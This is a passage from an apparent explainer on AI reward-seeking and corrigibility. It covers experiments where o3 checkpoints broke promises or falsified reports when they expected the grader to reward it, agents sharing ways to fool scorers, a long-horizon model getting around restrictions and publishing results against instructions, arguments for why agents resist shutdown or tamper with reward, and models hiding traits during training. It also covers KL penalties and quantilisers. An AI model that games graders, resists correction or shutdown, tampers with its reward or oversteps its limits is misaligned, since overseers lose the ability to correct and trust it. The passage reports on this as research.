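| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so even the early gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by 68. The pattern was similar in a second evaluation, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

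The documents made the late checkpoint keep its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. They did not teach it to break promises, since 87% is close to its rate of breaking them before it read any documents. The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest whatever the grader rewarded. That would affect the individual rates more than the gap between them.

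The 87% comes from a version of o3 that had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the released o3 broke its promises. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* who had studied o3's reasoning says the biggest open question is how much later training undoes this tendency and how much it only masks it. The commenter adds that later training has "definitely not completely undone" it.

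Anthropic's models provide related evidence. A monitor that reads internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Højmark and colleagues describe these as results about awareness of the grader, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

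The method has its own weaknesses. The style tests cover only programming, and the researchers could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. In some environments the models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them. Beliefs they did not recall could not change their behaviour, which would tend to make the measured gaps too small.

None of this contradicts Turner's narrow claim. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only as a means to something else, and they did not test whether any model values the reward number itself. But the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward, so it did not behave like a set of habits that ignores the grader. That dependence is enough to cause trouble, whatever the model ultimately valued.

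### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. The work was a project for ARENA, an AI safety training course, and vigji published the code, the documents and every output. This makes the result easier for outsiders to check than the o3 result, which depends on checkpoints that OpenAI has not released.

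Both experiments test whether reinforcement learning makes a model side with its grader. They use the same basic method, but their models differ much more. Before RLVR, Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. The o3 checkpoints came from the middle of a leading company's capability training run, which was probably much larger and more varied. If variety favours reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* proposes, the effect should be smaller in Olmo. A null result can also mean that the documents did not change the model's beliefs in a way that affected its work. Højmark and colleagues had to alter the standard fine-tuning recipe because the beliefs it implanted often did not show up in practical tasks.

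RLVR does make Olmo remark more often that it is being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often such remarks appear on five safety benchmarks. They were rare in pretraining (about 1%), rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference optimisation and rose again with RLVR. Their frequency roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter releases that differ only in that the later one had about three more weeks of RLVR. A model can evidently get better at noticing tests without becoming more inclined to do what the grader prefers.

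The Olmo 3 result is therefore evidence against the idea that any amount of RLVR produces measurable reward-seeking, but not against the trend in o3. It also suggests that Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking is too broad, unless he meant only the most heavily trained models. Running the same test on the release with the extra weeks of RLVR would help show whether the amount of training explains the difference.

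### Why a trait becomes more common

Reward-seeking may grow during training because it earns reward directly or because it accompanies something else that does, and the growth alone does not show which. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait. A trait is any feature of a model's behaviour whose frequency researchers can track. Apollo Research notes that, until now, people have mostly argued about these causes in qualitative terms.

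*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its standard form, the equation is

$$\Delta\bar{z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

For a language model, z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is how much weight training gives that attempt, and a bar means an average. The first term, selection, is the change that occurs because attempts with the trait score better or worse than others. The second term, transmission, is the change in the trait itself as it passes from one generation to the next.

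Suppose 40 of 100 attempts mention the grader, and 24 of those pass, compared with 18 of the other 60. If the next generation consisted of exact copies of the passing attempts, 24 out of 42 would mention the grader, or 57%. Dividing the covariance between mentioning the grader and passing (0.072) by the average weight (0.42) gives a selection term of 0.17, which accounts for the whole rise from 40%. A real update would move the share only part of the way. The result is the same whether mentioning the grader helped those attempts pass or the model tends to mention it when working carefully, in which case the trait spreads because it accompanies careful work.

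*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation by training a model on school mathematics problems with GRPO and tracking features of its internal activity. One version of the test held the trait scores fixed, which removed the transmission term. The researchers followed three features over 20 training steps, one whose initial correlation with reward was positive, one negative and one close to zero. The initial correlation was associated with the direction in which selection moved a feature, but was a poorer guide to how far the feature moved or by what path.

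*Beam Model Technical Report* reports a compatible result for alignment-related behaviour. A behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its frequency after reinforcement learning, although some behaviours changed dramatically between the two stages. Predictions improved when they also included how much reward the behaviour earned relative to the alternatives. A developer could use both measurements to estimate, before reinforcement learning begins, whether a rare habit of reasoning about graders is likely to become more common.

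### What a good score shows

Developers usually test a model's safety by putting it in situations where it could misbehave and grading what it does. Suppose a well-intentioned model passes such a test 99% of the time, and so does a reward-seeker that expects the grader to reward good behaviour. A pass then gives no evidence about which of the two was tested. It shows that the model can behave well when it believes someone is grading it, but not why it does so, and the reason determines how it will behave when it no longer believes this.

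Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeker to generalise badly when no grader is present, when the grader makes mistakes, or when the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about. Meinke cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example, arguing that training had surely never rewarded breaking into that company, so the agents must have extended a general pursuit of high scores to a new situation. That fits METR's finding that agents had been sharing ways to fool the scorer. But agents trained to solve security tasks by any available route might have done the same without believing anything about a grader, and the incident alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

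Training against bad behaviour has the same problem as testing for it. When a reward-seeker misbehaves and loses reward, it may learn only that graders penalise this behaviour in this kind of situation. Adding more situations to training greatly reduced the CoinRun agents' mistake, but it may not help here, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward in all of them. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from a 2025 experiment led by Bronson Schoen, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

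*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recommends looking for reward-seeking at successive training checkpoints as well as in the finished model. A contrastive test can distinguish models that an ordinary test cannot, because it makes the model believe that the grader and the developer disagree. The test may not stay useful, however. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the test works partly because no developer yet uses it as a source of reward. If one did, models could learn to pass it like any other test.

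## Why a reward-maximising agent can be hard to redirect

A developer who finds that a model has learned the wrong thing will want to stop it or retrain it. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. An agent that maximises reward may not be corrigible, even when its reward is accurate, because being stopped or given a different task can reduce the reward it receives.

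### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent expects to earn reward in the future.
2. If someone stops it or changes its reward, it will earn less of what it now maximises.
3. It can influence whether that happens.
4. Preventing the interruption costs less than the reward it would otherwise lose.

If all four hold, a policy that prevents the interruption earns a higher return than one that permits it.

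Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs, and an operator is about to switch it off for good. The robot can block the switch, but doing so carries a penalty of 5. With a discount factor of γ, the future reward from staying on is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which exceeds the penalty when γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.99 the future reward is 100, so blocking the switch leaves the robot 95 better off, while at γ = 0.5 it is only 2, so blocking leaves the robot 3 worse off.

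Even an unlikely shutdown can give the agent a reason to block the switch. At γ = 0.99, a 6% chance of shutdown puts 6 units of expected reward at risk, which is more than the agent would lose by blocking the switch.

Leike and colleagues point out that the robot can also have an incentive to switch itself off, which is its best option if it loses 1 unit of reward for each step it runs. Only an agent that expects exactly zero future reward has no incentive either way, so they define the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

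The argument is stronger for a language model agent that works for days than for a chatbot. The score comes at the end of an episode, so a shutdown halfway through a task loses the whole score, while a shutdown after the response doesn't affect it. This difference is one reason some researchers propose training agents over short horizons.

### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

The robot's reward was chosen to make the example work. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many of an agent's possible rewards would lead to the same behaviour. They took a reward function, which gives each state a number, and shuffled the numbers among the states in every possible way. Then they counted how many of the shuffled versions made a given choice optimal.

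Suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, in a library or in a garden. The rewards per step are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent goes wherever it gets 3. It chooses to be switched off in two of the six possible orders and chooses another state in the other four. With 1,000 states instead of three, it would choose to be switched off in only 1 in 1,000 of the possible orders.

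The general result covers agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. For any state where such an agent could stay forever, at least as many shuffled rewards make it optimal to end up somewhere else as to stay there. A switched-off agent can't go anywhere else, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, for example, most rewards make it optimal to avoid an immediate death, including rewards that are very different from the game's score.

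Turner and colleagues also define power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the best return available from state s under reward R, and the average is taken over the rewards the agent might have. The formula leaves out the reward for already being in s and rescales the rest to a per-step figure. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

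The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, a certain symmetry between the options and, most importantly, an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it.

### Whether the counting means anything

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that results from shuffling rewards are weak evidence about the agents people will actually build. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't show the person was close to becoming one. Adding more crimes increases the number of bad shuffles without making the person any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues partly accept the point, since designers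 try to choose good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't create a bad incentive.

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a sensible agent would regard Dreamland as much the same as being switched off. In the second case, comparing the number of states inside and outside Dreamland doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do.

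Dreamland weakens the counting argument more than the original argument. A robot that earns its reward by sorting parcels loses that reward both in Dreamland and when it is off, so it still has a reason to avoid both.

Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, which would require an agent to want power almost regardless of the harm to others. This distinction matters for forecasts of catastrophe, but an agent that blocks its off switch is already a problem for someone who only wants to redirect it.

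### Trained policies and optimal ones

The main objection is that training doesn't produce optimal policies. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible from every state, including states that never came up in training, but real training shapes a policy only through the situations that did. If nobody reached for the off switch during training, the agent was never rewarded for blocking it, so any blocking would have to come from planning or from habits learned in other situations.

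Turner now gives this objection great weight. In May 2023 he added a note to his earlier post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying the post's narrow claims were correct but the post was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He also criticised its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

Later work tries to avoid assuming that agents are optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider decision-makers that range from optimal to random, and find that many are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter can point them at different outcomes. If most outcomes require the agent to stay on, most settings of the parameter lead it to stay on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar, which argues that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both results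 depend on which goals training tends to produce, so Thorstad's objection to counting applies to them too.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue less formally, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, that a model trained with RLHF could learn to represent outcomes, predict which actions lead to them and consistently choose those that lead to outcomes it favours. Such a model could avoid shutdown without being optimal, as long as it understood that shutdown would prevent an outcome it favoured. Theirs is a position paper, and they call it an open question how far existing policies plan this way.

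### When the agent can reach its own reward

An agent may also tamper with its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would do so even if its operators never made a mistake in rewarding it.

In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which rules out the first hypothesis.

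The test can be worth making even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the box usually shows 0.4 and γ is 0.99. If the hypothesis is true, the paper adds 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 60. At a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 0.6, and the test takes only the effort of holding up the paper.

From then on, the agent gets the most reward by making sure the camera keeps registering a 1. People who might take the paper away threaten that reward, as does anything that could damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for all the energy it could use to protect the camera. This conclusion assumes that the agent can gain that much power and would beat people in a contest.

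One of the paper's six assumptions is that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person does. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends this against the objection that a trained agent may not be trying to maximise reward at all. An agent with 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do it. Cohen argues that the agent would find this strategy effective elsewhere too.

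That argument gives good reason to expect such agents to model their reward, but weaker reason to expect them to pursue it above everything else, since an agent can know how its reward arises and use that knowledge only when a task calls for it. The o3 experiments on beliefs about graders suggest that training can push a model some way towards such pursuit, but those models were not the long-term planners that Cohen and colleagues describe.

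Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a partial remedy called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent uses its present reward function to evaluate every future it considers. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it sorts and could rewrite its program to give itself 1,000 per step for doing nothing. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive should rewrite the program, but one that uses current-RF optimisation leaves it alone, because its present reward function assigns zero to a future with no sorted parcels.

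A legitimate correction can look just as bad to the robot. If the operator wants it to sort letters instead, no parcels will get sorted then either, so the robot has a reason to resist. A designer can remove this reason by making the robot plan as though its reward function will never change, but the robot will then prepare badly for changes that do come. This also doesn't protect the camera, because a fixed reward function can still receive false information.

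### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, address a narrower problem: how to stop an agent from learning to avoid interruptions because it has experienced them. Their answer depends on how the agent estimates Q(s, a), the return it expects after taking action a in state s. Two standard algorithms move this estimate towards different targets:

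$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action in the next state, s′. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if a person forced it.

Suppose a robot can sort parcels indoors for a reward of 6 or go out and unload a lorry for 10. On half of its trips outside, a supervisor takes over at the lorry and turns the robot back, and it gets a reward of 0. With no discounting, Sarsa values going out at 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values going out at 10, because unloading is still the best action at the lorry, so the robot keeps going out and the supervisor can still interrupt it.

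Sarsa must be corrected to use the action the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor imposed. Policy-gradient methods have the same weakness, and Leike and colleagues say a simple change can sometimes fix it. This matters for language models because developers usually train them with policy gradients.

Formally, an agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns, with the interruptions removed, approaches the best one for the original task. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the chance that an interruption takes effect rises towards 1 over time, but the agent must still get enough uninterrupted experience to learn. Q-learning meets this standard if it explores enough. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an ideal agent with unlimited computing power can meet it in any deterministic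 environment that a computer could simulate.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a game that tests for this problem. An agent must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50, and it loses 1 per step. Half the time, a tile in the corridor stops the agent and holds it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the tile. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to press the button takes 14. The direct route earns either 42 or about −100, for an average of about −29, while the detour always earns 36, so the agent gets the most reward by pressing the button.

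The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption. In those, the direct route earns 42 and the detour 36, so the agent scores higher by leaving the button alone. Leike and colleagues call this score an imperfect approximation, which can fail if the agent knows in advance whether the tile will stop it. The guarantee for Q-learning doesn't cover the game as built, because the tile holds the agent in place while it keeps losing reward, instead of overriding its action.

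Safe interruptibility also gives an agent no reason to keep its off switch working. A robot that is indifferent to being shut down won't cut the switch's wire to avoid a shutdown, but it might do so because the wire is in its way.

### The off-switch game

Another proposal gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch working. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent tries to satisfy a human's preferences as fully as it can but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

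Suppose the agent's plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the human to decide, a rational human who knows the plan's value would allow a good plan and switch the agent off if the plan is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The agent does best to wait, because the human's decision is based on information the agent lacks.

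This incentive vanishes as the agent becomes certain. If it is sure that the plan is worth +10, acting and waiting have the same value, so it gains nothing from keeping the switch.

Human error further weakens the incentive to wait. If the plan is good with probability p and the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 10p − 10ε and acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p). The agent should wait only if ε is less than 1 − p, meaning that the human is wrong less often than the agent's plan is bad. If the human errs 10% of the time, an agent that is 60% confident in its plan should wait, but one that is 95% confident should not. An agent with a mistaken model of the human could be 95% confident in a bad plan, and the switch matters most in that case.

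The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which an agent and a human both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the agent has to learn it from what the human says and does. Cohen and colleagues argue that agents that solve assistance games only approximately can fail in much the same way as the agent with the camera, by interfering with the evidence about the goal.

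*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, examines agents that learn a reward and pursue it at the same time. Such an agent may steer the learning or refuse to learn. Suppose a household robot will ask its owner on Friday whether to clean or cook, and expects 10 points of reward a day for cleaning and 3 for cooking. If it is scored on whichever task the owner chooses, it can gain by burning Thursday's dinner, which makes the owner more likely to choose cleaning. A safer robot would treat the answer as evidence of the owner's preference, and would be unable to raise its score by changing that preference.

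### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had previously disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and during limited internal use it sometimes got around the restrictions.

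In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions and published them on a public website. The company's usual tests before deployment had not revealed this kind of behaviour.

Training an agent on the final result strengthens its habit of trying again. If each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, an agent that makes up to 50 attempts succeeds 92% of the time. Unless the reward also penalises overstepping, it doesn't distinguish an obstacle that the agent should overcome, such as a failed calculation, from one that somebody put there on purpose.

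OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the model had been doing badly. It added a monitor that reviews the whole session, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

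OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end, but it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small replay and a short period of use inside one company.

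A persistent agent keeps working when something gets in its way but may stop as soon as its operator tells it to, whereas a resistant agent acts to prevent the operator from stopping or changing it. OpenAI's account describes persistence and does not mention any attempt by the model to prevent the pause or the retraining. A direct test of resistance would give an agent a clear order to stop when it is close to finishing, along with some means of avoiding the order.

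An agent that treats every restriction as an obstacle might come to treat an order to stop the same way, since a restriction is a kind of instruction. Better memory for instructions would help an agent that forgets a rule, but it wouldn't prevent an agent that remembers the rule from working around it.

### Reasoning about the effects of training

An agent could also resist correction by behaving during training in whatever way would keep its goals unchanged. Ngo and colleagues argue that RLHF would give a highly capable, power-seeking model an incentive to hide its power-seeking during training and testing.

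Suppose a model believes that one answer is right but that the grader expects another. It might give the expected answer to prevent training from weakening its honesty. A model with bad goals could preserve them in the same way.

This reasoning has the same form as the shutdown argument. Training might remove a trait that the model has reason to keep, and a single answer can affect what training does. A model that understands this can try to protect the trait by hiding it whenever showing it would lower the score.

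The expected answer alone would not reveal that a model was protecting its honesty, because a model that only wanted a high score would give the same answer. Telling the model that nobody will use the score for training could distinguish the two motives, as in the earlier example of fitness-seekers. A model that was protecting its honesty would then have no reason to give the expected answer.

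## Safeguards that limit how far the agent optimises

When a reward function may contain undiscovered errors, a designer can choose not to maximise it fully. Early stopping does this by ending training early. Other methods let training continue but limit how far the policy moves from a trusted one, how selectively it picks actions, what it may do in pursuit of reward, or how far ahead it plans. All of these methods give up some reward for protection against the errors, but they differ in how much reward they give up and how much protection they provide.

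### The KL penalty

A KL penalty charges the agent for departing from a reference policy π₀, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where y is a response, r(y) is its reward and β is the price of each unit of divergence. This objective has an exact solution, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives line by line. Start by defining the policy

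$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(Zπ*(y)/π₀(y)). When this replaces r(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels out and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the result is the same for RLHF and RLVR, which differ only in where the reward comes from.

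Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because the language model could then write only one text. They interpret the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

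Suppose a model gives a sound answer with probability 0.99 and an exploit with probability 0.01, and the grader gives the sound answer 1 and the exploit 5. With the penalty at β = 2, the odds of the exploit can grow by a factor of e^(4/2), or about 7.4, which raises its share from 1% to 7%. At β = 0.5, the factor is e^(4/0.5), or about 3,000, and the exploit's share rises to 97%.

The protection depends on how much the grader overrates the exploit. If it scored the exploit at 15 instead of 5, the exploit's share at β = 2 would be 92%, and heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty altogether. Small errors are much less dangerous. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a good answer and a mediocre one each have probability 0.49 and an exploit has 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. At β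 = 0.05, the average true value rises from 0.74 to 0.86, because probability shifts mostly from the mediocre answer to the good one. The exploit becomes the most likely answer only when β is below about 0.006.

Recent tests of the KL penalty on language models are mostly discouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a weak AI judge, first without the penalty and then with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. A heavier penalty might have prevented it, but the model would also have learned less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the penalty weight on a smaller model and found this trade-off. It argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction,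 so it holds back improvements as well as exploits.

The KL penalty can even preserve an exploit. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already making the model exploit its checker less. A stronger penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of sound answers and exploits, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training. They propose penalising the size of the policy gradient instead. They reason that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change, such as different formatting, greatly alters the score, and that large gradients are a sign of such peaks. Their method did better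 than a KL penalty with a learned reward model, rule-based mathematics rewards and an AI judge. It does not protect against a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong, and its theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among separate tokens.

### How an agent can use up a KL budget

The main objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is that the reference policy, which is usually an imitation of people, can allow behaviour that those people would never show. A model that has never seen how people act in a new situation cannot rule out much, and it should rule out simple behaviour least of all. An agent seeking reward can then pick one of the behaviours the model still allows and do it routinely.

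They tested this with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how positive the student's replies sounded. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it or never started learning. So they gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for each conversation.

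With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent could not force silence every time, but it used nearly the whole budget trying. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

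A policy that always does what the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations diverges from it by about 10 nats, since ln 22,000 is about 10. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the reference policy while moving much further from the people that policy imitates. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, 20 nats averages 0.08 per token, so a developer who watches the per-token average could easily miss the change.

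Their theory suggests that more data would not help much. For an idealised imitator, they prove that the KL penalty for switching to a nearly reward-maximising policy after an unprecedented event depends on how simple the event and the goal are, not directly on how much human behaviour the imitator was trained on. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly.

One proposal is to replace the reference policy with a pessimistic one. If three plausible models of a person give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0, the pessimistic policy uses the lowest, 0. Any policy that might take the action then has infinite KL divergence from the pessimistic one, so the penalty rules it out. By contrast, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, ordinary language models give almost every response at least a tiny probability, so an ordinary KL penalty forbids almost nothing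 outright. When the models of the person disagree too much to leave a clear choice, the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a pessimistic policy efficiently.

### Satisficing and quantilisers

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected reward passes a threshold. Suppose a trading program has to make a profit of 5%. It could buy bonds, or it could make 500% by causing a market crash and betting on it. Both plans pass, and nothing in the rule favours the bonds. If the program examines the most profitable plans first, it will choose the crash. The threshold excludes only low-scoring plans, and dangerous plans usually score very high. The program could also satisfy the rule by handing the account to another program that maximises profit.

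Jessica Taylor's quantiliser limits how unusual the agent's choice can be. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often people would ordinarily take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

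Selecting the top fraction raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q. If D is the trusted distribution, P is the quantiliser's and c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm done by action a, then

$$P(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{P}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

If people cause some disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 100. This limit holds even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful, and however highly the proxy scores them. The second property is an advantage over a KL penalty. In the earlier example with a 1% exploit, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses the exploit 10% of the time, whether it scores 5 or 5 million. Among all strategies that guarantee this bound on harm, the quantiliser has the highest expected reward.

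A bound of 1 in 100 on the probability of a disaster may still be far too high, and the bound rises over repeated decisions. If an agent applies q = 0.1 separately to each of three decisions, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. The designer can keep the factor at 10 by having the agent rank whole plans instead, but then the agent is much less selective about each decision and gains less reward.

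*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In the first, the program rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the reinforcement-learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In the second, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In the third, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to raise its score, which Carey counted as cheating.

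The quantilisers learned from recordings of people, using only those with high proxy scores. They beat the reinforcement-learning agents on the intended measure in all three tasks. Compared with an agent that imitated all the recordings, however, a quantiliser did substantially better only with the one-legged robot, at q = 0.01, and quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Carey also shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate an action. If people's ordinary behaviour has large benefits that the proxy doesn't measure, selecting by proxy score can lose them.

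*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how a designer should choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The paper adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilisers. MIRI answers that building a maximiser would be a bizarre act for a person, so a quantiliser would rarely do it. This answer holds only if the distribution makes such acts rare. Turner and Tadepalli's argument about shutdown, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), also applies to a quantiliser whose base distribution gives all outcomes equal probability.

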